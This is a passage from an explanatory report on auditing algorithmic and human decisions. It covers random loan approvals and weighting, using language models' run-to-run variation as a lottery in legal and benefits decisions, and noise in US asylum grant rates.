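The lender can estimate the default rate among all applicants with inverse probability weighting, which divides each borrower's outcome by their probability of approval. A borrower who had a 1 percent chance of approval therefore counts as 100 applicants. Pooling the two groups of borrowers without weights would underrepresent refused applicants, who make up half of the applicants but only 1 percent of the borrowers.

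| | Borrowers | Defaults | Approval probability | Weight | Estimated defaults if everyone had a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 10,000 | 600 | 100% | 1 | 600 |
| Refused by the model, approved at random | 100 | 20 | 1% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,100 | 620 | – | – | 2,600 |

The weighted default rate is 2,600 out of 20,000, or 13 percent, compared with 6.1 percent unweighted. With the same weights, the auditor can compare approval rates among equally creditworthy people in different groups, without the extrapolation that the New York bail audit required. The lender can also use the sample to test any later model that uses the same information.

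The weights are correct only if the lender knows each applicant's probability of approval and follows the random draw. If a manager replaces a few unpromising applicants, the borrowers no longer represent the people refused. As with resubmitted Medicare requests, the lender should also keep the result of the first draw when someone reapplies. Otherwise, a person with a 1 percent chance per application could raise it to almost 10 percent by applying 10 times.

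Small groups require extra loans, just as they require extra cases in a reserved sample. For a minority group with the same default rate, a margin of error of 3 percentage points would require about 680 loans to its members, at an expected cost of $410,000. Full results also take years, because a three-year loan can default in its third year.

### When exploration pays for itself

A lender can have its own financial reason to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. It has been refusing one group of applicants, but now thinks there is a 40 percent chance that 90 percent of them would repay and a 60 percent chance that only 70 percent would. Each test loan loses $100 on average, so 100 test loans would cost about $10,000 and show fairly clearly which rate is right. If the repayment rate is 90 percent, each later loan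 to this group earns $500 on average. Because the chance of that is 40 percent, the test is worth $200 per future applicant and pays for itself if at least 50 more apply.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for applicants whose recorded information is identical. A lender that values profit today more than profit later should be lenient at first, become stricter as evidence accumulates, and stop lending to the group if the results are poor enough. It then learns nothing more, so a few unlucky early defaults can lead it to refuse good borrowers forever. A lender that cares only about its long-run average profit should always keep some chance of approval.

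An audit may need more random approvals than a profit-seeking lender would choose to make. Learning the error rate for a small group may never repay its cost, because too few members of the group will apply. A regulator that wants this information would probably have to require it or pay for it.

Approving some refused applicants at random may cost little relative to the size of a large lender's operation. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8 percent of decisions at random lowered the system's performance score by about 0.5 percent. But those decisions were about how to collect existing debts, and lending to someone who can't repay is a costlier mistake.

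### Which refused applicants to approve

The lender can give some refused applicants a higher chance of approval than others. Suppose that 10 percent of the 2,000 refused applicants just below the cut-off would default, along with 18 percent of the next 5,000 and 30 percent of the 3,000 with the lowest scores. The table compares three ways to distribute 100 loans among these 10,000 applicants.

| Design | Loans just below the cut-off | Loans in the middle | Loans at the bottom | Expected loss | What the lender learns |
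|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform exploration | 20 | 50 | 30 | $60,000 | The default rate of all 10,000, within 7.8 points |
| Bounded exploration | 100 | 0 | 0 | $30,000 | The default rate of the top 2,000, within 5.9 points |
| Unequal chances | 60 | 25 | 15 | $45,000 | The default rate of all 10,000, within 10.4 points |

Uniform exploration gives the best estimate for everyone refused, but it means lending the most to people who are likely to default. With bounded exploration, the lender approves no one below a set floor. This costs half as much here and shows whether to move the cut-off a little, which is what a lender cares about most, but it provides no evidence about the 8,000 people below the floor. With unequal chances, anyone might be approved, and the weights correct for the differences. A borrower from the top group counts as about 33 people and one from the other groups as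 200. Without the weights, the lender would estimate a default rate of 15 percent instead of 20.

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes a version of bounded exploration that adjusts both the floor and the frequency of exploration as the estimates improve. In the paper's experiments, exploration without a floor cost more. The paper proves that the method can correct a biased estimate of the applicant population, but the proof assumes that the distribution of scores has a single peak. An auditor who wants to know about people below the floor has to rely on that assumption.

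They also suggest smaller trial loans. In our example, lending $500 instead of $5,000 would reduce the expected loss from $60,000 to $6,000 if the default rate stayed the same. The rate might change, because someone who can repay $500 may be unable to repay $5,000. Each small loan therefore costs the lender less but is less informative, so the lender may need to make more of them.

A lender can also randomize the cut-off. If the usual cut-off is 620, it could draw a separate cut-off for each applicant, anywhere between 580 and 660. The chance of approval is then 25 percent for someone with a score of 600, 50 percent at 620, and 75 percent at 640. This gives a lot of information near the usual cut-off. It also shows how refusal affects people who would normally get a loan, but it does so by refusing some of them. If the lender draws cut-offs only between 580 and 620, nobody loses a loan because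 of the experiment, and the design becomes a form of bounded exploration.

### Using the algorithm's own probabilities

Besides measuring error with the weights above, the auditor can use the same random approvals to measure a loan's effect on the borrower. This requires an outcome that can be recorded for both approved and refused applicants, such as total debt two years later. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) shows how to do this for any algorithm whose approval probabilities the auditor can calculate. Among applicants with the same probability, only chance determines who is approved, so approval can serve as an instrument, like the coin toss between two patent examiners.

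Random approval is useful as an instrument because approved applicants don't always take the loan. At the British lender, about 12 percent didn't. Suppose 88 percent of approved applicants in an experiment take the loan, none of the refused applicants do, and the approved group has an average of $440 more debt than the refused group two years later. If approval affects debt only through the loan, each loan added an average of $440 / 0.88 = $500 of debt.

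For fixed rules with no random draw, Narita and Yata's method is a form of regression discontinuity. For each real applicant, they calculate the average approval probability among very similar imaginary applicants. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and the auditor looks 10 points either side of each applicant's score. For an applicant who scored 618, the range runs from 608 to 628. The rule would approve 8 of those 20 points, so the probability is 40 percent. For an applicant who scored 600, the range ends at 610, so the probability is zero and the auditor drops that person from the comparison.

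A real model may use hundreds of inputs, which makes its cut-off a complicated boundary that nobody can draw. The auditor can instead change all of an applicant's inputs slightly at random, run the model many times, and calculate the share of runs that end in approval. The auditor then compares approved and refused applicants, adjusting for this share. The comparison is valid if the outcomes applicants would have, whether approved or refused, change smoothly across the boundary. The auditor can therefore estimate some effects near the boundary of nearly any fixed rule.

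Narita and Yata used this method to study US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government distributed by formula. A simple comparison suggested that each additional $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Hospitals near the eligibility boundary showed no such benefit. Narita and Yata also simulated a system that randomizes a small segment of cases and applies a fixed model to the rest, much like a lender that approves some refused applicants at random. Their method's estimates had smaller errors than those from the alternatives they tried.

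A fixed cut-off also makes it possible to detect some errors without data on refused applicants. If the cut-off is 620, the lender breaks even at a 20 percent default rate, and borrowers who score between 620 and 625 default 12 percent of the time, people just below 620 would probably be profitable too. If women in that range default 8 percent of the time and men 12 percent, the cut-off holds women to a higher standard. Dobbie and colleagues applied this same test to examiners' judgment instead of a cut-off.

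### A lender that approved people without scoring them

Few lenders have published the results of random approvals. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo accepted 39,579 applications in the usual way, refused 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), which uses the same data, the company granted the random loans without scoring the applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one earlier group of studies with similar data, by Banasik, Crook and colleagues.

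Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those accepted in the usual way. The model apparently screened out many people who would not have repaid, but the difference is too large for selection alone to explain. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had failed to repay, the rate for accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58 percent. The randomly approved group must have differed in some other way, perhaps because its members applied at a different time.

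The random sample was mainly useful for showing which statistical corrections work. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on accepted applicants and tried to predict how well they would perform on the random sample. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Predictions that ignored refused applicants were off by about 0.12. Reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble all applicants did no better. A Bayesian method, which fills in the missing outcomes many times using predicted default probabilities, was off by 0.01.

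Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8 percent if it used this method to decide how many people to accept. They found that guessing refused applicants' outcomes to train a better model has only modest potential. A lender could therefore take one random sample, find a correction that works for its own applicants, and rely on it for a while. It would need a new sample when its applicants changed, and the unexplained gap at Monedo suggests that this can happen quickly.

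### Harm to borrowers

About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments. They had asked for the loans, but the lender had skipped its usual check on whether they could repay. The $60,000 in our example counts only the lender's losses, not the harm to borrowers.

Wei mentions damage to a borrower's creditworthiness as one such harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) includes it in a simulation where each approved applicant's credit score changes depending on whether they repay or default. Suppose repayment adds 15 points and default subtracts 100. If 80 of 100 borrowers repay, the average score of all 100 falls by 8 points, and the 20 who default may have trouble getting credit for years.

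A lender's profit is also a poor guide to the borrower's welfare. The British lender earned money from people who kept topping up loans at 663 percent, so a model that found more such people would look accurate if judged by profit. An audit should therefore compare the later debts and missed bills of randomly approved applicants with those of applicants who remained refused. With 100 loans, it would detect only large effects.

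The lender could reduce the harm by making smaller loans, setting a floor, or forgiving the debts of borrowers who default. In our example, full forgiveness would raise the cost from $60,000 to as much as $100,000. The lender could not announce the forgiveness in advance, because some people would then choose not to repay and the measured default rate would be too high. A lender that won't pay to protect these borrowers leaves them to bear part of the cost of improving its model.

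### People respond to the cut-off

*Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) shows that a cut-off can affect people whether or not they pass it. The paper reanalyzes an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about $10 if they scored in the top 15 percent on an exam. Comparing students just above and just below the cut-off suggested that receiving the money improved their later test scores. But having a cut-off had a negative effect more than twice as large, possibly because many students thought they had no chance and gave up. Overall, the program lowered achievement. The estimate depends on an assumption about how students would have ranked without the program.

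Borrowers may respond to a credit cut-off too, although the Malawi experiment doesn't show how. Suppose a lender secretly approves some people with scores of 600 and finds that they repay well, so it publicly lowers its cut-off from 620 to 600. People with scores of 590 may now pay down a credit card to qualify, and people with scores of 610 may stop trying to improve. People who score 600 under the new rule may therefore differ from those the lender secretly approved. Because secret approvals only measure how people behave under the old rule, the lender would have to announce different cut-offs to randomly chosen groups, and see who applies and who repays, to learn how people would respond to a new one.

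### When someone else bears the risk

A lender that approves the wrong person loses its own money and can limit the loss in advance, whereas a court that releases the wrong person may put someone else in danger and can't limit that harm by setting a budget. This difference in who gets hurt matters more than the similarity between bail and lending, which Wei treats as examples of the same mathematical problem. In the invented bail example, 44 of the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Releasing 10 of the 100 by lottery would probably lead to four or five such cases. Some might only be missed court dates, but a victim of a new assault would have good reason to object that the court had released the attacker to improve its data.

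Courts can instead learn from existing disagreements among judges, which add no new risk. They could also limit random release to minor charges where judges often disagree, but they would then learn nothing about the most serious cases. A child protection agency has the same problem if it wants to know what happens when it doesn't investigate cases where its staff believe a child is in danger. An agency that pays cash benefits is closer to a lender, since a wrongly approved claim costs public money but rarely injures anyone.

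## Language models as adjudicators: whether their own variation can be used

A lender with a fixed scoring model has to add randomness to learn about the people it refuses. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, already has some randomness. It builds its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece partly by chance, so it may approve a claim once and refuse the identical claim the next time. An agency that lets such a model decide cases can't assume this variation will work like a rotation of judges, because recent models give the same answer each time on many cases, and when their answers do vary, outsiders often can't tell why.

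### A war crimes appeal decided 100 times

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A war crimes tribunal had convicted a senior officer of helping an army that attacked civilians. The main issue in the appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn used a 2 × 2 design to write four versions of the case, varying an earlier ruling by the same tribunal and the defendant's attitude. The earlier ruling supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The ruling was legally relevant, though not binding on the judges, while the defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant.

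Posner and Saran ran the May 2024 release of GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, with percentages calculated from the counts and differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
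| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent supported doing so and 76 percent when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. Whether the defendant was sympathetic had no significant effect. The judges, by contrast, were harsher on the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, because its decisions were much like the law students'.

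Posner and Saran also tested six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, each at two settings. The models followed precedent in 11 of these 12 tests. Sympathy affected their decisions in four tests, once in the opposite direction from the judges. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful, since the details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

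### How often repeated runs disagree

GPT-4o gave both answers in three of the four versions. With a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for overturning, two randomly chosen runs would disagree about 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

A later model varied much less on an easier case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a lawsuit over a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 had to choose between the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which has no cap. It chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. The runs used GPT-5's default temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, so randomness had not been turned off. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time.

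Harder questions produce more disagreement. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 federal appeals in which one of three judges had dissented, and asked each of three models 20 times who should win. They set the temperature to zero, which should make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 still gave both answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight they gave the arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this instability to the case of a Virginia judge who lost his job after deciding a child custody case by coin toss.

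Those three models are about two years old. Tests of newer ones in 2026 mostly use narrower tasks. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label contracts, and repeated runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash disagreed on 6 of 90 labels in one condition and 9 of 90 in another. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice. Its two lists overlapped by 78 percent, compared with 88 percent for the lists of two human experts. But *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five specialized models that return a choice and a probability. On questions outside the law, four of them made identical choices both times, and the fifth did so in 96 percent of cases.

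The amount of variation depends on the model and the question. If an agency plans an audit around this variation, a software upgrade could make the audit impossible.

### Treating the runs as a lottery

None of these studies used the variation to estimate how decisions affect people, but standard methods could do this. Suppose a benefits agency runs a model 10 times on a claim and 7 runs approve it, so the probability of approval is about 0.7. If the agency uses one more run to decide the claim, it can apply inverse probability weighting, as the lender did with its random approvals. An approved claimant with this probability counts as 1.4 people (1/0.7), and a refused one as 3.3 (1/0.3). If only chance separates the approved claimants from the refused ones, the weighted difference in their later health or debt estimates the effect of approval.

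Comparing runs of a model has one advantage over comparing judges' decisions, which may depend on things that aren't in the file. Every run uses the same text, so a difference between runs can't reflect hidden facts about the claimant.

Ten runs give a poor estimate of a claim's approval probability. With 7 approvals, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. A hundred runs would reduce the margin of error to about 9 percentage points, which is feasible with software but not with judges. The agency would also have to stop running the model several times and following the majority, a common way to make models more reliable. Under a majority vote of 11 runs, a claim with an approval probability of 0.7 would be approved 92 percent of the time, so most of the useful variation would disappear.

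Establishing where the variation comes from is harder. Posner and Saran gave each GPT-4o run a seed, a number that is supposed to fix the model's random choices so that anyone can reproduce the result. When they later repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. Given how often GPT-4o upheld each version, we would expect about 20 to change if the seeds had no effect. A log of the seeds would therefore not have let an auditor reconstruct the decisions.

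Blair-Stanek and Van Durme list several possible causes of variation between runs, including small rounding differences between servers and changes in the order of calculations when the servers are busy. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that its models' verdicts varied between runs and that a routing service had sent the calls to several providers. The study recorded which provider handled each call but could not separate the provider's influence from chance.

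Such causes can be correlated with the type of case. Suppose an agency processes emergency claims overnight, and the servers that handle overnight calls happen to return more approvals. The approved group will then contain more emergencies than the refused group, even among claims with the same measured probability. The weights won't correct this, and the agency may wrongly conclude that approval leaves people worse off.

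### Cases on which every run agrees

Suppose the model approves 600 of 1,000 claims in every run, refuses 300 in every run, and varies on the other 100. Its variation can be used to compare approval with refusal only for those 100 claims, because the rest have no overlap. If 40 of the 300 consistent refusals are mistakes, further runs will repeat them.

The cases that vary also tend to be the borderline ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one model five times on grading tasks, and the model's verdict changed only when it put the probability of a pass between 0.4 and 0.6. Repeated runs therefore don't reveal a model's confident mistakes. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, one model answered 24 of 30 items consistently but got three of those wrong, and another answered 25 consistently but got four wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which had models predict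 the results of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of something, such as a web page), warns that repeated votes by one model are not independent evidence.

GPT-5's perfect record leaves an auditor no variation in its decisions to use. In one version of the accident case, a flexible legal standard in South Dakota pointed toward the Kansas cap, and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party. GPT-5 applied the cap in every run, but only about 18 percent of the judges did. The experiment counts GPT-5's answer as correct, although Posner and Saran are not certain that the standard requires it. If judges decided many such cases, some injured people would receive $250,000 and others $750,000, and researchers could compare how they fared. If GPT-5 decided them all, nobody in this position would receive the larger sum, so researchers could not make that comparison.

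An agency could try to create overlap by raising the model's temperature. In Posner and Saran's tests, GPT-4o's results did not change significantly between 0.3 and 1.0, and they avoided higher settings because those add too much noise to the answers. Even if a higher setting produced some approvals in cases the system consistently refuses, those approvals would come from a less competent version of the system.

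### Two models on the same 1,000 cases

The leniency design's monotonicity assumption is also much easier to check with software. Unlike two patent examiners, two models can decide the same cases, so an auditor can count the violations directly.

The following example uses invented numbers and standard methods. Models A and B each decide 1,000 benefit claims.

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
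|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| A refuses | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Model A approves 69 percent of claims and model B approves 63 percent, a 6-point difference in leniency. But they disagree on 120 claims, or 12 percent. In 30 of these, B approves and A denies, even though A is more lenient overall, which violates monotonicity.

As with the patent examiners, such violations can reverse the sign of a leniency estimate. Suppose approval reduces a person's debt by $1,000 in the 90 cases that only A approves, and by $4,000 in the 30 that only B approves. If the agency assigns claims to A or B at random, the estimated reduction is

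(90 × $1,000 − 30 × $4,000) / 60 = −$500

Approval seems to add $500 to people's debts. B's 30 cases have a total weight of −0.5, compared with −0.09 for the violations among São Paulo's judges. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe one condition under which the estimate would still be valid. If approval had exactly the same effect on 30 of A's 90 cases as on B's 30, the two sets would cancel out, and the estimate would be the average effect on A's other 60 cases.

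If an auditor has both models' answers, the agency can draw lots only in the 120 cases where the answers differ, as with the two decision rules proposed for Medicare. The agency then compares approved and refused people within each kind of disagreement. This doesn't require monotonicity, and it gives the correct average reduction over all 120 cases, $1,750. If debts have a standard deviation of $5,000, the 95 percent margin of error is about $1,800, compared with about $10,300 for the leniency calculation.

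Real models may disagree in both directions, with which one is stricter depending on who is on trial. In the war crimes case, Llama 4 Scout was more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one of its two settings, was more likely to uphold that of the sympathetic one. But Gemini's pattern disappeared at the other setting, so it may have been noise.

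Run-to-run variation complicates the count of monotonicity violations. Suppose A approves a certain kind of claim in 70 percent of runs and B in 60 percent. If each model runs once, B alone will approve about 18 percent of these claims (0.6 × 0.3), even though A is always more likely to approve. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) addresses this problem for human officials, such as parole judges whose rulings may depend on the time of day. It replaces monotonicity with a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity, which requires the more lenient decision-maker to be at least as likely as the stricter one to approve every kind of case. An auditor should therefore run each model many times on each file and compare approval probabilities rather than single answers.

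A second model provides little evidence about the 280 claims that both models refuse. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that pairs of models gave the same answer 70 to 79 percent of the time, but each model matched the actual court's decision only 46 to 54 percent of the time. Similar training may lead models to the same answers, or the summaries may have favored one side. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, panels that mixed two models predicted about as well as panels using only one. To get evidence about shared refusals, an agency still needs to approve some claims at random or have people decide a reserved sample.

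### Why the draw must come from outside

Asking a language model to make the random choice itself doesn't work well. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1 percent of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. One model came close to the right rate, but its choices were predictable, which an auditor who checked only the rate would have missed. The other three rarely selected anything. In a related test with two models, an explicit instruction to choose randomly and independently helped, but separate runs that received the same information still tended to make the same choice.

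The models did much better when the researchers supplied a random number with each request, following it in 383 of 384 answers. In a larger test at the 1 percent rate, all four models selected every request whose number called for review, but there were only six such requests. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the randomness in trusted code outside the model. The same code could also select the requests, so that selection would not depend on the model following the number.

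An agency can also use a model's own variation if it adds an outside random draw. It can run the model 10 times on a claim, store the answers, and have an ordinary random-number generator pick the one that takes effect. If 7 of the 10 approve, the probability of approval is exactly 0.7, so the weights no longer rest on an estimate. Whether the answers differed because of chance, a busy server or a change of provider no longer matters. Variation can substitute for random assignment only if each case is settled by something outside the model that is recorded and independent of the case. The differences among the model's answers then serve only to identify doubtful claims.

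This procedure gives a claimant with 7 approvals out of 10 runs a 30 percent chance of refusal, even though a majority vote would have approved the claim. The agency could reduce that harm by drawing lots only when most runs refuse, so that the draw could only help claimants. But it would then learn only about claims that most runs refused.

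## Asylum decisions: the case for consistency and its limits

A system that decides every similar case the same way, as GPT-5 did in the accident case, leaves an auditor little to compare. Many people would gladly accept that, because the differences between officials that economists use for research also mean that the outcome of a case can depend on who happens to get the file. US asylum decisions show how large those differences can be.

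To win asylum, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. An asylum officer interviews people who apply on their own initiative and refers most of them to an immigration judge, who considers the claim from scratch. Someone who loses there can appeal to an administrative board and then to a federal court. A person who is wrongly refused may be sent back to a country where they face prison, torture or death.

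### Judges in the same building

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed decisions at all four levels of the asylum process, including 133,000 by asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Administrators assign cases to judges to even out the workload, mostly through an automated process and without regard to the merits. The study compared judges on the same court who had each decided at least 50 cases from the same country.

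| Court | Applicants from | Court's average grant rate | A strict judge | A lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Albania | 67% | 5% | 96% |
| Miami | Colombia | 30% | 5% | 88% |
| San Francisco | India | 52% | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | China | 36% | 9% | 81% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases, so the margins of error are about 5 and 7 percentage points.

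Because cases were assigned at random, we can infer that if the two New York judges had heard the same 100 Albanian cases, they would have disagreed on at least 91 of them. Assuming each case has a right answer, one judge must be wrong in every disagreement. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 91 percentage points, and one of them is wrong in at least 45 percent of these cases. The grant rates don't show which one. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding correctly while stricter judges pull down the average.

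The study also reports which characteristics went with a higher grant rate. Applicants with a lawyer or other representative won 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent for those without one, but part of this gap may exist because representatives turn down weak cases. Female judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and male judges 37.3 percent. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agency granted asylum less often, roughly in proportion to their years there, while former private immigration lawyers, nonprofit staff and law teachers granted it more often. These are correlations, because judges' sex and careers are not randomly assigned. Among asylum officers, men granted slightly more claims than women (44 and 41 percent), so sex alone is a poor explanation for the gap among judges.

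Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suspected that judges differ mainly in how readily they believe applicants and in their political outlook. They knew of no evidence that disagreement about the law explained the differences. Large gaps are not inevitable. In one regional asylum office, no officer's grant rate for Ethiopians was more than 50 percent above or below the office's average of 72 percent. Training and review by supervisors may account for consistency like this.

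### Grant rates in 2025 and 2026

*Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that collects court records, shows that the gaps persisted. Judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. These figures are harder to interpret than the older ones because they combine all nationalities and several years of changing policy. A judge's rate also depends on the type of docket. TRAC found that one judge denied just under 14 percent of claims in San Francisco and 94 percent after moving to Cleveland.

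Since then, asylum has become rare in every court. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted 5.5 percent of claims in June 2026. The rate had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent under President Biden. During fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38 percent of the bench at the end of fiscal 2024. New appointments explain only part of the fall. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the last six fiscal years, three-quarters denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

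The rules also changed. In *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen interviewed Eva Saltzman, a judge whom the government fired in July. She said that new rulings by the appeals board had disqualified people whose claims would clearly have qualified three years earlier. The article also shows that a judge's grant rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. One new Chicago judge granted 13 of 802 cases, or under 2 percent, but he had ruled 511 of them abandoned. He granted about 6 percent of the 225 cases that he either granted or denied.

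The two sides disagree about which period's decisions were wrong. A White House announcement quoted in *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (The Asylumist, 2026) describes the earlier grants as "rubber-stamped". *Trump effectively ended asylum* (Romo, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court will soon consider whether some of the changes deny people due process. EOIR (2026), the agency that runs the courts, says its new judges are committed to hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly".

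### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, treat gaps like these as one example of a problem that also affects doctors, food inspectors and companies. In an interview, The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein defines noise as "unwanted variability in judgment" and gives asylum as an example. He describes three sources:

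- Level noise comes from differences in overall strictness. One judge grants more claims than another across the board.
- Pattern noise comes from differences in how officials respond to particular kinds of case. One judge doubts disability claims based on depression but accepts those based on chronic pain, and a colleague does the reverse.
- Occasion noise comes from the same person deciding differently at different times, for instance when tired or in a bad mood.

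In the invented example below, half of each judge's cases involve political persecution and half involve religious persecution.

| | Political claims granted | Religious claims granted | All claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Judge D | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Judges A and B differ in level, meaning that they grant asylum at different overall rates. Judges C and D have the same overall rate but differ in pattern, so every applicant's chances depend heavily on which of them hears the case. Published gaps in grant rates can therefore understate the noise in a court.

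The leniency design depends on level noise, and pattern noise breaks its monotonicity assumption. An economist could use the difference between A and B to estimate the effect of asylum, but could not use C and D, because they are equally lenient overall.

### Measuring noise without knowing the right answer

In a noise audit, several officials independently decide the same files, and the auditor measures how far apart their answers are. For amounts of money, Collins explains, the usual score is the difference between two answers divided by their average. If one person sets a price of $200 and another $400, the score is 200/300, or about 67 percent. The auditor averages this score over all possible pairs. For a yes-or-no decision, the auditor can count the pairs that disagree. If three of five judges grant a claim and two refuse it, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree.

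A noise audit is much easier than measuring error because nobody needs to know the right answer. The results often surprise the organization. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*, one study of insurance underwriters found five times as much noise as executives expected. In a study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

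A standard audit would miss occasion noise unless some officials saw the same file again months later without being told. Asylum judges often have to decide whether they believe the applicant. An audit that used only written files would leave out the testimony, so the judges would need to watch a recording of the hearing.

### The case against noise

The first argument against noise is about fairness. Two people with the same claim are entitled to the same answer. If they get different ones, the only reason anyone can give them is that a clerk's computer sent them to different courtrooms. No legislature voted for outcomes to vary this way, and no official would defend the variation in public. *Refugee Roulette* opens with Robert Jackson, who as attorney general told Congress in 1940 that it was repugnant to justice for a judgment to depend largely on the personality of the judge, which he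 called "a purely fortuitous circumstance".

The second argument is about accuracy. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that bias and noise both produce errors, and that algorithms reduce errors to the extent that they eliminate noise. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because a lenient judge who wrongly grants one claim doesn't help the person whom a strict judge wrongly sends home. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can encode discrimination, but he thinks a properly built one has great promise for reducing it.

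Sunstein also says in the interview that algorithms "give the same answer every time". That is true of a fixed scoring formula, but not of the language models whose answers changed between runs.

### When removing noise helps

Suppose the right award in a benefits case is 5, and three officials would award 2, 4 and 6. A standard measure of their error squares each mistake and takes the average:

(3² + 1² + 1²) / 3 = 11/3 = 3.67

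We can split this into two parts. The officials' average award is 4, which is 1 too low, so their squared bias is 1² = 1. The noise is the average squared distance of their awards from their own average:

(2² + 0² + 2²) / 3 = 8/3 = 2.67

The two parts add up to 3.67. A machine that always awards 4 has the officials' bias but none of their noise, so its error is 1. A machine that always awards 2 is just as consistent, but its error is 3² = 9, more than twice that of the officials. A machine that always gives the same award has a smaller error than the officials only if that award is within about 1.9 (the square root of 3.67) of the right one.

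The argument is weaker for yes-or-no decisions. A machine can award 4 as a compromise between 2 and 6, but it can't partly grant asylum. If a certain kind of applicant qualifies but most judges would deny the claim, a machine that always follows the majority of judges will deny every such applicant.

| Share of judges who would grant asylum | Wrong refusals with a randomly drawn judge | Wrong refusals with the machine |
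|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% |

The machine removes all the noise in both rows. It also removes every error in the first row, but in the second it denies asylum to the 40 percent of applicants who would have been assigned a judge who correctly granted it. So for yes-or-no decisions, reducing noise reduces errors only where most officials are already right.

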